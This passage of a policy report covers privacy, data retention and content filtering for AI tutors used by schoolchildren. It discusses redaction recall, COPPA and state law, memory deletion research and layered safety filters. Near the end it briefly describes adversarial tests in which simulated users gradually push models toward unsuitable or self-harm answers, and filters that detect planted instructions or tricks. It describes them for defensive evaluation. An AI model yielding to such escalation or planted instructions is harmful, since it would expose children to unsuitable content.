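Processing data on the pupil's device, or on a machine the school owns, protects privacy further because the original text or sound never reaches another company. Zhang and colleagues ran their whole redaction system on one high-end laptop. At the speed they measured, the most accurate version would take about 31 hours to process one dialogue from each of the example district's 10,000 pupils. A version with a smaller model would take under eight hours, so it could redact a day's logs overnight. Both are probably too slow for live chat, where the provider would have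 to use a simpler method, such as matching names against the roster.

The provider should also store identities separately from conversations, under different access rights. An engineer investigating a crash can then read a chat labeled only with a code, without learning whose it is unless the child typed her name. The provider can still link the two databases, but a thief who copies only one of them learns less.

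Finally, the platform can send the model a shorter context. To explain 3/8 + 1/4, the model needs the worksheet and perhaps the last few messages, but not last month's essay about the pupil's family. A shorter context will sometimes leave out something useful, which the pupil will then have to repeat.

### How much automatic redaction misses

Token replacement protects only the names that the software finds. Researchers measure detection with recall, the share of the personal information in a text that a tool finds.

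Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, studied 1,000 sessions from an American tutoring platform that had already used Presidio, a popular Microsoft tool, to remove personal information. The platform had missed 159 names. Small differences in typing could make Presidio miss a name. In the team's simulated examples, it caught "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia", and children often skip capitals. Presidio also removed a lot of maths. In nearly 65% of the messages it redacted, it removed something that was not personal, often a number it mistook for a driving licence or a course code.

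The team then filled the gaps with invented names and details and tested two versions of Presidio and six commercial language models on the result. With basic instructions, the tools found 58% to 78% of the personal information. Gemini 3 Pro found 82% of it in ordinary conversation but only 59% in passages full of maths, which makes it less reliable for a maths tutor.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by splitting the job into two stages. Small models and fixed rules first mark everything that might be personal, and a larger model then classifies each item as one to remove or keep. The best version found about 98% of personal information on both platforms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, processing each dialogue whole, found 77% on one platform and 39% on the other, where conversations were longer. But on the set chosen for difficult names, Gemini found 100% and 94%, while the two-stage system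 found 89% and 94%. A provider should therefore measure recall on text like its own pupils' before relying on these figures.

The evidence on essays is more encouraging. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* reports that a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task found 95.9% of the personal information in *The Cleaned Repository of Annotated Personally Identifiable Information*, a collection of over 20,000 student essays. But the writers were taking an open online course, and a 10-year-old's spelling would probably lower the score. *SEFORA* (2026), another essay collection, used human inspection as well as automatic tools to keep names out of the published version.

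If 6,900 of the district's daily messages contain personal information, as estimated earlier, and each contains one item, a tool with 78% recall would miss about 1,500 items a day, and one with 98% recall would miss about 140. Both would probably miss "we moved to my grandmas". Redaction is worth doing, but the provider should still treat the redacted text as personal information and restrict what the model provider may do with it.

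### Voice and biometric data

A speaker's voice can identify them even after their name is removed from a recording. The amended COPPA rule covers biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise someone, and Germano lists voiceprints and face templates among them.

Even a plain voice recording normally needs parental consent, but a provider may collect one without it to respond to a child's request. The provider must delete the file immediately afterwards, and its notice must explain both the purpose and the deletion. An AI tutor that transcribes a spoken question and then deletes the audio could use this exception, but a company that keeps recordings to improve its speech recognition could not. A transcript stored under the pupil's account still needs permission, like any typed message.

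The AFT standard prohibits all biometric data collection, including gaze tracking and emotional inference, unless the school customer approves it in writing. It exempts Microsoft's Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help pupils practise public speaking, as long as the pupil starts the activity and the products use the data only for coaching. A speaking coach has to analyse speech, so some exemption makes sense, but a district should ask exactly what these products measure.

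Removing the microphone would be the simplest way for the example tutor to protect pupils' voice data. But it would exclude pupils who find typing hard, and the same standard requires support for dictation. If the school's laptops are powerful enough, the tutor can transcribe speech on the device, which protects the data and still allows dictation.

### Selling data and showing advertisements

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law will prohibit companion chatbot operators from selling personal information they collect from children through the chatbot. Under the text published by CalMatters, operators may generally use or share this information only as necessary to provide or maintain what the child requested, protect safety and security, comply with the law, or defend legal claims.

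The law allows an operator to show a child a labelled, age-appropriate ad based on her age, approximate location or device, or on an interest in goods or services that she expresses during the session, if the operator does not use this information to profile her. The operator may not target ads using her activity on other services or personal information from the chat. If a 14-year-old tells the family version that she wants new football boots, an ad for boots would probably be lawful. If she says that classmates mock her weight, an ad for a diet product would not be.

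This allowance is of little use to the school version because California's student-privacy act prohibits targeted advertising there, and the AFT standard prohibits any use of pupils' data for advertising. For the family version, COPPA requires a parent's separate consent before a provider discloses data from a child under 13 to a third party for advertising or in exchange for payment. A provider that charges parents for the tutor would do better to leave out ads.

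### Training models on pupils' data

Training a model on pupils' work is hard to undo, because a company cannot simply delete one child's essay from a finished model. For children under 13, the FTC's 2025 amendments require a provider to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Sending a question to a model provider for an answer is integral, but disclosing data "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" requires the separate consent. The parent must give it through a distinct action, such as ticking a second box, and the provider cannot refuse the child the tutor if the parent declines.

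The requirement has a gap because it covers only disclosure to third parties. A platform provider that uses the data to train its own model does not need a second permission under the rule, although the notice must describe that use and the parent's original consent must cover it. A school cannot give that consent for parents if the training serves the provider's own commercial purposes. Adam's Law may narrow the gap in California. Its limits on data use do not mention training, but a provider would struggle to argue that it must train a general model to help a child with fractions.

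The AFT standard is much stricter. It bars providers from using pupils' or teachers' data to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model, even if they first remove names or use the data to generate synthetic data (artificial examples that imitate real ones). The ban covers data collected before the agreement and continues after the contract ends. It applies only to products designed and marketed mainly for education, so it may not cover a general office assistant that a school also uses.

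The standard has one exception, for safety and security. A provider may process pupils' data to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming and bullying, and to evaluate or improve a specific safety classifier, a model that flags dangerous messages. The provider must use as little data as possible, keep it no longer than necessary and maintain records for audits. On request, a senior officer must also confirm each year that nothing learned from this data has passed into other models or products.

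The standard has separate rules for telemetry, which it defines as technical data about how the product runs, de-identified so that nobody can reasonably link it to a pupil or teacher. A provider may use telemetry for security, debugging, capacity planning and "product improvements", but not to train generative models, profile users or advertise. "Product improvements" is broad, and the research on timestamps shows that de-identifying logs is difficult. A district should ask which fields the provider counts as telemetry and how precisely it records the times.

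### Does a training ban make children less safe?

A training ban could leave developers of child-safety models without realistic data. Children misspell words, drop capitals and mention serious things in the middle of a homework question, and adults who invent examples may not imitate this well. Zhou and colleagues found only two public educational datasets with personal information marked, neither in maths. They also warn that synthetic data can inflate a tool's scores if it lacks the language and errors of real conversations.

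In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on real transcripts raised the share of personal information detected by the larger open model they tested from 56% to 89% on one platform and from 9% to 47% on the other. Recognising abuse is a different task from finding names, but both depend on understanding how pupils write.

Those gains required only 1,105 training dialogues, about a ninth of what the example district would produce in a day at one dialogue per pupil. Researchers could recruit enough consenting families to collect that many dialogues outside the school product. Signs of abuse are harder to collect because they are rare. If one dialogue in 5,000 contained such a sign, 1,105 dialogues would probably contain none, and child-protection specialists would have to write examples or search far more conversations.

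The AFT standard's exception partly solves this problem because it lets a provider improve its classifier with pupils' real messages. The exception is less clear about whether a provider may use a badly handled conversation to teach the tutor's main model a better reply. A tool that removes names may not qualify either, because the exception lists harms to users and threats to security but not redaction. The standard's drafters could clarify both points without opening pupils' data to general training. Pupils often cannot refuse a tutor their teacher assigns, so the ban is worth keeping even if it makes some safety research slower and more expensive.

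## Setting retention, deletion and memory

The 10-year-old's teacher may look at her message about fractions and her stomach aches this week, and a counsellor may need it this month, but nobody will need it to teach her when she is 15. Unless the platform provider has set a date for deleting the message, it will probably still exist by then, because storage is cheap and deletion takes work.

### The written retention policy

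COPPA lets a provider keep information from a child under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected the information. Since the 2025 amendments, the rule has explicitly barred the provider from keeping it indefinitely. Under eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, the provider must also have a written policy that gives its purposes for collecting the information, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

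An entry for the example tutor might read: "We store chats so that pupils can finish their work and teachers can review it. Teachers review work at the end of a unit, which takes up to 12 weeks. We delete chats after 90 days." According to *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, by Newby, Razmazma and colleagues, a promise to keep chats "for as long as necessary" would not be enough. The policy must appear in the online privacy notice, not in a separate linked document. The policy can group data into broad categories, and a company does not need a separate one for children if its general policy meets the requirements.

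During the rulemaking, companies asked to keep some data indefinitely, for example to prevent fraud, preserve game scores or honour lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but said a provider could choose a reasonable, finite period for any of these purposes, such as a set time after the child last used the service.

The COPPA rule sets no maximum retention period, as The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) notes, but past cases show what the FTC considers too long. Newby and colleagues cite its case against Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, which kept data for three years whether or not the account was active, unless a parent asked for deletion. Improving a model does not justify keeping data indefinitely. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan re COPPA Amendments*, Khan (2025) quoted an earlier FTC statement that "Machine learning is no excuse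 to break the law." That statement was about Amazon, which the agency had accused of keeping children's data indefinitely to refine Alexa's voice recognition.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, criticised the ban shortly before he became the FTC's chairman. He argued that if a policy only has to name a date, a company could comply by promising to delete data after 200 years. If the ban requires more than that, he said, it adds nothing to the old requirement to keep data no longer than necessary. He also warned that adults might find their childhood diaries and photographs erased. The 200-year objection is weaker than it sounds, because such a limit would still break the necessity requirement, and parents can challenge a published date more easily than a vague promise. The warning about lost diaries matters for a writing tutor, so a provider should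 let pupils download their essays before it deletes them.

A district should also check what a provider means by deletion. The *Children's Personal Data Retention Policy* of Outschool, an online learning platform, counts anonymising or aggregating data as deletion if nobody can reasonably use the result to identify a child. That definition works for a count of completed lessons but works poorly for chats, because redaction tools miss too many identifying details.

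Old data also makes a breach worse. In June 2026 the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit future retention after a breach exposed information on more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

### Six places where a conversation survives

A deadline protects pupils only if the provider applies it to every copy. Six places matter most:

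| Place | What deletion involves | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Remove the messages, attachments and search-index entries | Search the database for a planted phrase |
| Persistent memory | Remove the notes and anything the model later wrote from them | Inspect the memory store and question the tutor in several ways |
| Safety logs | Remove flags and copied excerpts, including those at the filter company and in staff email | Trigger a test alert and look for it after the deadline |
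| Backups | Let them expire, or destroy the key that decrypts them | Restore an old backup on a test machine and search it |
| Model provider's logs | Use zero data retention or a short fixed period | Read the contract, account settings and audit reports |
| Trained weights | Retrain without the data, or delete the model | Inspect training records; testing the model can reveal leftovers but cannot prove that none exist |

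For most of these checks, a tester can put a distinctive invented fact, such as a pet iguana called Brompton, in a test pupil's chat, delete the chat, and then search for "Brompton" everywhere. Hiding a chat from the pupil's screen is not enough, because COPPA counts information as deleted only when it is no longer in retrievable form and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business.

Engineers rarely edit a backup to remove one child's messages. They let the whole backup expire, usually after some weeks. If they restore last week's backup after a crash, the chats they have deleted since then come back, so they need a list of deletions to repeat. The list should contain only record numbers so that it doesn't become another copy of the deleted data.

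### Deleting a chat does not clear the memory

Persistent memory is harder to clear than chat history because a language model writes most of it. The model turns messages into notes, then uses those notes when it writes new ones. In a test run for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model produced 967 notes from 2,795 messages. The example tutor might store "lives with grandmother" in October and "often tired, long bus ride from grandmother's" in November. Deleting the original chat would not remove either note. *Forget the Lineage* also reports that one version of mem0, a memory framework for AI agents, copies the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

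*MemCut* (2026) tested how much personal information survives deletion, using 456 facts. When the researchers deleted only the message that disclosed a fact, the assistant answered fewer questions about it correctly, but 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from other stored material. Searching for related messages and deleting those too left 48% to 86% recoverable, and letting a language model choose what to delete left 39% to 76%. A provider that searches a pupil's history for "grandmother" and deletes the results will probably leave much of the related information behind.

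*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had received an invented secret, which the researchers then deleted, with matched agents that had never received it. A single question recovered the secret from the first group in about two thirds of cases and never from the second, so lucky guessing does not explain the recoveries in this experiment.

More thorough deletion works much better. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested several ways of removing invented secrets planted in chat histories. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing only the original text left up to about a fifth of the secrets extractable. Rewriting the affected summaries from cleaned text roughly halved that share. Purging everything, or replacing the secret with a redaction mark in every layer,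 reduced it to zero.

These experiments used artificial tests and often small models, so a school tutor's exact rates will differ. But they all support deleting the notes along with their source. To do this, the provider can record which chat each note came from, or it can wipe the pupil's whole memory. Wiping everything is simpler, and a maths tutor loses little, because a few exercises will show again what the pupil finds hard.

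*Forget the Lineage* proposes cryptographic erasure, in which the provider encrypts data and later destroys the key. Destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable. For a tutor, this works only if the provider also encrypts the derived notes and has no readable copy elsewhere.

Parents face the same problem with consumer chatbots. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that removing an item from ChatGPT's memory summary does not guarantee that it disappears from the chat history. A parent who wants to remove a child's information should delete it from both the memory summary and the chat history.

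### What zero data retention costs

A provider that stores nothing has nothing to delete, but zero data retention at the model provider alone still leaves the platform provider's copy.

If the platform provider stores nothing either, privacy improves a great deal, but adults have no record of what the child and the tutor wrote. A teacher can't check whether the pupil or the tutor wrote an essay, and parents can't read the chats. If a child reports that the tutor told her something frightening, an investigator can't find out what it wrote, and the provider can't fix the fault. Under the AFT standard, published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, a school that chooses zero data retention is solely responsible for keeping any records it needs, and many schools have no system for this. A tutor without any logs would also fall short of England's product standards.

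The example district would do best with zero data retention at the model provider and a short chat history at the platform provider. Teachers would keep the chat history they need, and the model provider would no longer hold a copy they never use. Because the model provider could not check old logs for misuse, the platform provider would have to do so.

### Who decides whether the tutor remembers

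Under the AFT standard, the district decides whether memory is on, but it must turn off any memory feature that its retention and deletion policies, or equivalent controls, do not cover. If memory is on, pupils must be able to see what the tutor has saved about them, permanently erase it, and use the tutor with memory switched off. Parents of younger pupils can do this through the school.

The standard gives a provider up to 180 days to delete data from active systems once the district starts a deletion. It also allows up to 180 days for backups, but does not specify whether the two periods overlap. If one follows the other, a chat could remain stored for almost a year after someone asked to delete it. A district should negotiate a shorter limit, such as 30 days for active systems.

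Adam's Law, in the text published by CalMatters, requires persistent memory to be off by default for children from 1 July 2027 and allows only a parent with a linked account to turn it on. Many school products have no parent accounts, so neither the district nor anyone else can turn memory on for children using those products.

The rules are looser for pupils aged 16 and 17. Storing old chats that a pupil can choose to continue does not count as memory unless the operator uses them to build a lasting profile of the pupil. The law also appears to allow memory by default at these ages if the operator has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

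The exception for continuing old chats starts at 16, so the law may count it as memory when a younger pupil reopens yesterday's chat. A 13-year-old who drafted half an essay with the tutor on Monday might then have to start a new chat on Tuesday. The provider can reduce the inconvenience by saving the essay as a separate document that the pupil opens herself.

Memory does not include information needed for safety, for identifying the user or for device settings. The exception for "educational settings" is ambiguous, so a provider should rely on it only for settings in the narrow sense, such as grade level and text size. It can track progress by storing scores from graded exercises, such as "4 out of 10 on unlike denominators", without taking anything from the conversations. This seems the safest reading, though a court could disagree.

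Adam's Law limits memory but sets no general deadline for deleting chats. A California State Assembly analysis of a chatbot bill with similar definitions describes an "ephemeral mode" that would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. Adam's Law as enacted does not define such a mode, so a district that wants one has to ask for it in the contract.

### A parent asks to delete a crisis chat

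Adam's Law also requires operators to keep some chats. The duty begins when the operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The operator must then keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in usable and exportable form, for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account during that time.

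Suppose a 12-year-old using the family version writes on 10 September 2027 that she is going to hurt herself that night. The provider judges the threat credible and imminent and notifies her mother. Three weeks later, the mother asks the provider to delete everything because she doesn't want a company to hold such a record.

Under Adam's Law, the provider must keep the crisis conversation until at least September 2030. Parents can still make requests under California's general privacy act, but that act does not require a company to delete data it needs to comply with another law.

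COPPA complicates the case because the girl is under 13. It lets a parent tell a provider to delete a child's information at any time, states no exception for state preservation laws, and overrides inconsistent state rules. The FTC has accepted legal compliance as a reason to keep data for a limited period, but it was discussing retention policies and did not say what happens when a parent directly orders deletion. A provider can reasonably argue that both laws allow it to keep one conversation for a fixed time, but no court will have tested this argument before the duty starts in July 2027.

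The provider should therefore delete as much as it can. It should move the crisis conversation, and any others that indicate a risk of self-harm, to a separate store that only a few named people can open. It can delete the fractions chats, the essays and the memory notes, and disable the login while keeping the account record. It should then tell the mother in writing what it has kept, why and until when, and offer her a copy. If the girl were 14, COPPA would not apply and the provider could rely on Adam's Law with much more confidence.

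In the school version, the mother would normally ask the district, but FERPA gives her no general right to have the record deleted. California requires school contracts to include a certification that the vendor will not keep pupil records after the contract ends, which could conflict with the three-year duty. The district and provider should agree in advance who will hold a crisis record if the contract ends before the three years are up.

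The preservation duty may also have a gap. When a threat is imminent, an operator may connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of notifying a parent. If it does only that, it has arguably not given the notice that starts the duty. It could preserve the chat anyway, but it would then have weaker grounds for refusing a parent's request to delete it.

### When a court orders a company to keep chats

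A court can suspend a deletion schedule because of a lawsuit that doesn't involve the people in the chats. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI called the order an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

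MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats ended for those marked for deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It may therefore have kept ChatGPT conversations that American teenagers deleted that summer, even though they could no longer see them. In March 2026 the same judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

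OpenAI said in 2025 that the preservation order did not affect its education product, ChatGPT Edu, or customers with zero data retention contracts. This gives schools a strong reason to choose zero data retention at the model provider, because a company cannot hand over logs it never stored.

The platform provider still has its own logs, and it should be able to pause deletion for particular accounts and dates. Otherwise a lawsuit about one pupil could stop deletion for all 10,000. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a review by the law firm Duane Morris, describes an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate terms that protect privacy. A company has a better chance of getting such terms if it can show the judge a working tool for pausing deletion this narrowly.

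### Removing data from a trained model

A company that has trained a model on a chat could retrain it without the chat, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such exact removal computationally infeasible for large language models. Retraining is more realistic for a small add-on to an existing model. For example, a provider that has adapted a model to grade essays can go back to the original and repeat the adaptation without one pupil's work.

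Researchers have therefore tried machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) tested 11 methods against four criteria and found that none met them all. The model should forget the data, keep its other abilities and not reveal that someone removed the data, and the company should be able to show the user evidence of the removal.

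Tiwary and colleagues' addition improved the results, but it drafts each answer with the original model and rejects drafts that draw on the data meant to be forgotten. The company therefore still holds and uses a model that contains the data, and a parent who asked for deletion could reasonably object. Even after unlearning, later training can bring back what a model seemed to have forgotten, a problem that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines.

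The FTC's 2022 order against Kurbo and its later order against Edmodo required the companies to destroy models or algorithms built with unlawfully collected children's data. The agency may use this remedy less in future. FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. A district has little reason to rely on either unlearning or a later FTC order when its contract can bar training on pupils' data from the start.

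### A sample retention schedule

Most of the periods below are suggestions for the example district, based on how long somebody needs the data. The three-year period for crisis records and the period for audit papers come from Adam's Law, and the 180-day period for access logs is the AFT standard's minimum. A court order can extend any of these periods. The district should also check California's rules on pupil records.

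Under this schedule, a chat is deleted from the main database after 90 days and from the last backup 35 days later, for a total of 125 days. If a parent or the district asks for earlier deletion, the provider has 30 days to clear active systems and the same 35 days for backups. At 200,000 messages a day, the chat history never exceeds 18 million messages. Keeping chats for three 180-day school years would raise that to 108 million.

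| Data | Reason for keeping it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | Pupils finish work; teachers review it | After 90 days |
| Essays and feedback | Teachers review them; pupils download copies | 60 days after the school year ends |
| Exercise scores | The tutor chooses the next problem | At the end of the school year |
| Memory notes | A parent has turned memory on | At the end of the school year, or as soon as someone erases them |
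| Embeddings and caches | Find relevant passages; answer faster | Embeddings with their source; caches after 24 hours |
| Voice recordings | Transcribe the pupil's question | Immediately after transcription |
| Model provider's copy | Generate the answer | At the end of the session |
| Safety flags that staff have dismissed | Find and fix false alarms | After 30 days |
| Crisis records covered by Adam's Law | Legal duty | After three years |
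| Access logs without message text | Investigate misuse | After 180 days |
| Backups | Recover from a failure | After 35 days |
| Account and roster entry | Let the pupil log in | 60 days after the pupil leaves, or with the last crisis record linked to the account |
| Audit papers, with no real chats in them | Show compliance with Adam's Law | Five years after the provider withdraws the tutor |

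## Filtering content for different ages

The provider also has to control what the tutor writes, because deleting a chat does not help a child who has already read something harmful in it. The example district's pupils are aged 9 to 16, so one standard will not suit them all.

Filtering for age involves adapting answers to the child as well as blocking forbidden subjects. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of a child who asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer can be unsuitable for her if it includes adult sexual detail. She needs a simple explanation and a suggestion of which adult to ask for more.

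### The same question at 10 and at 15

Suppose two pupils are planning a piece of writing for health class, and both type "what do drugs do to you". A refusal would be wrong at either age, since a teacher set the topic. For the 10-year-old, a good answer might be:

> A drug is something that changes how your body or brain works. Medicines are drugs that can help you when a doctor or parent gives you the right amount. Others, like alcohol and the nicotine in vapes, can harm a growing brain, and some make people want more until it is very hard to stop. If anyone offers you a pill or a vape, it's safest to say no and tell an adult you trust. Which drug does your assignment ask about?

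For the 15-year-old:

> Many drugs act on the brain's reward system, which is partly why people become dependent on them. Cannabis slows reactions and makes it harder to remember things, while opioids such as fentanyl can slow breathing until it stops. Fake pills sometimes contain fentanyl, and you can't tell by looking. If someone won't wake up or is barely breathing, you should call 911 and give naloxone if you have it, because it can reverse an opioid overdose. For your essay, you could explain what one drug does in the brain and what its risks are. Which would you choose?

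The answer for the older pupil names fentanyl because she is more likely to come across a counterfeit pill, and leaving it out would make her less safe. Neither answer explains how much to take, where to buy drugs or how to hide using them. If the 15-year-old asked about doses next, the tutor should decline to give them and explain the danger. The tutor doesn't need proof that the assignment exists, because both answers would be suitable even if there were no assignment.

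### What the law requires providers to keep out

If the tutor counts as a companion chatbot, Adam's Law will require its operator to take "reasonable measures" against certain content from 1 July 2027. Under the text published by CalMatters, the chatbot must not:

- encourage a child to harm herself, take narcotics, drink alcohol or adopt disordered eating
- encourage a child to cause others physical or severe emotional harm
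- try to diagnose or treat a child's health problem, unless it is a regulated medical device designed for that
- engage in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child, or depict anyone in it, including in a sexual deepfake
- discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or a suitable adult
- encourage a child to get round parental controls or hide her use of the chatbot

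The rest of the list concerns advertising and emotional attachment.

The word "encourage" still permits teaching, so both answers about drugs would be lawful because neither promotes drug use. The rule on diagnosis is stricter. When the 10-year-old mentions that her stomach hurts every day before school, the tutor may suggest that she tell her grandmother or the school nurse, but it should not tell her that she has anxiety. Adam's Law also states that these rules do not prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances, so a provider cannot cite it as a reason to block those subjects.

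The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA), the federal law on school filtering, applies only to schools and libraries that receive certain federal funds for technology, mainly discounts on internet access through the E-rate programme. They must block images that are obscene, show child sexual abuse or are "harmful to minors", meaning sexual images without serious value for children under 17. Schools must also monitor pupils' online activity and teach them how to behave online. Local school boards decide what else is unsuitable.

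CIPA's blocking requirement covers only visual depictions, so it doesn't require a district to block a written explanation of puberty. The requirement matters more if the tutor can find or generate pictures. The district's network filter may detect only that a laptop has connected to the tutor, because the provider's server fetches the picture and sends it over an encrypted connection. CIPA binds the district, not the provider, so the district should use the contract to require image filtering inside the tutor.

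### Six layers of protection

Filtering starts with the model's own training. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for how its models should treat users aged 13 to 17. The models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults, and be clear about what to expect. They should also take extra care with subjects such as dangerous activities, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company built these protections into that model's training. Training adds no delay, and a trained model can handle requests whose wording is not on any filter's list. But training works less well if the model has no indication that the user is a child.

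A platform provider also should not assume that its tutor behaves like a model provider's own product for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a consumer service for ages 13 to 17, with extra safeguards on by default and no version for younger children. A platform provider that calls a model from its own software should ask whether any under-18 rules apply to those calls, and how to indicate the pupil's age. Anthropic expects organisations serving minors to add their own filtering and monitoring. It may supply a child-safety system prompt, but it warns that such measures are "not infallible". It also audits these organisations and can suspend those that keep breaking its rules.

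Age-specific instructions are the easiest layer of filtering to add. Arif and colleagues tested 13 models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing indicated that a child was asking. With one added sentence saying that the model was responding to a child aged 7–11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. Clues in the child's own wording helped about half as much. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but a gain of 1.67 points is large enough to take seriously. The platform can take the grade from the roster and add it to the prompt without the pupil's name, and the extra sentence adds almost no delay. However, models may not always follow the instruction, especially late in a long chat.

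An input classifier checks the child's message. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples, and both are language models retrained to sort text into categories of harm. Other classifiers follow a written policy that the provider can edit. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers six such policies:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
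- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI warns that poorly defined policies lead to gaps or overly broad filtering. A policy that prohibits "drug content" would block both health assignments, while one that prohibits "help with obtaining or using illegal drugs" would not. The six policies are for teenagers, so the district would need stricter versions for its younger pupils.

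Input classifiers are good at catching open requests for pornography or threats against a classmate. They miss questions that seem harmless but lead to unsuitable answers, and hints from children about trouble at home. How much delay a classifier adds depends on its design. *GLiGuard* (2026) criticises the common approach of using a model that writes out its verdict as text, and proposes a model that checks in a single pass for 14 kinds of harm and 11 ways of tricking a model. A platform can also hide the delay by running the classifier while the main model starts its answer. But by then the message has reached the model provider, so software that removes names and phone numbers still has to run first.

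Restricting the tutor's sources keeps out unsuitable web pages and the hidden instructions they may contain. It usually adds no delay, because searching a few hundred worksheets is faster than searching the web. It cannot remove what the model learned in training. An approved file can also be wrong for some pupils, such as a page from a high-school health unit for a 9-year-old, so each file needs a grade label. Older pupils doing research will need more than worksheets, so the provider can add a list of approved sites for them.

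An output classifier checks the answer itself, so it can catch a graphic reply to an innocent question. It is less reliable when an answer would harm only a particular child, such as dieting advice for a pupil who has stopped eating. It also adds the most noticeable delay. Suppose the model takes five seconds to write 200 words and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The pupil sees the first words after 5.2 seconds if the classifier checks the whole answer at once, or after 1.2 seconds if it checks 40 words at a time. Each check should include the earlier text, because a sentence can change the meaning of the one that follows.

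Some harm is visible only across a whole conversation. A 13-year-old might ask how many calories an apple has, then how long people can go without food, then how to convince her mother that she has already eaten. *SaplingGuard* (2026) notes that most filters still judge a single message, a single answer or one message with its answer, which is not enough when the risk depends on the dialogue or the user. OpenAI uses a safeguard it calls "safety context" to combine signals from several conversations. A review that runs after each exchange adds no delay, but it can only change what happens next. Such a review also requires software to process everything a child has written, so the provider should limit who can open the results.

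| Layer | Catches best | Often misses | Delay for the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Clear requests for harmful content, in any wording | Children it has no reason to recognise as children | None |
| Age-specific instructions | Answers too adult in tone or detail | Problems late in a long chat | Almost none |
| Input classifier | Open requests and threats | Hints, and harmless questions with bad answers | Short, and partly avoidable |
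| Restricted sources | Unsuitable pages and planted instructions | What the model already knows | Usually none |
| Output classifier | Graphic or dangerous answers | Answers harmful only to this child | A second or more if it holds back text |
| Conversation review | Patterns across messages | The first harmful answer | None if it runs afterwards |

### How well filters handle children's messages

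Current models do well on most hard cases, but results vary by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of the August version of its Sol model on difficult conversations drawn from real use. The model met the company's standards for under-18s in 98.7% of self-harm cases and 97.1% of those on sexual content, but in only 86.5% of those on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities and 80.8% of those on eating disorders. These rates do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, did better in all six categories OpenAI tests, with the largest gains in the two weakest.

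Content is harder to filter in long conversations. Arif and colleagues had a simulated child ask innocent follow-up questions that gradually pushed the tutor towards an unsuitable explanation, such as the meaning of a phrase she had heard older pupils use. Scores fell by as much as 0.96 points on the five-point scale. In OpenAI's tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in self-harm conversations complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The company did not observe a rise in bad responses in its live experiments. A newer model can still do worse in ways that matter to a school, so the provider should rerun its own tests before every change of model.

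English results do not predict results in other languages. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Answers in Urdu scored significantly lower than answers in the other three languages. Smaller models had the biggest drops, while several stronger models did at least as well in Urdu as in English. Hindi scores did not differ significantly from English scores overall. A Californian district would mainly need results for Spanish, which this study did not cover, and for any other language its pupils often use at home.

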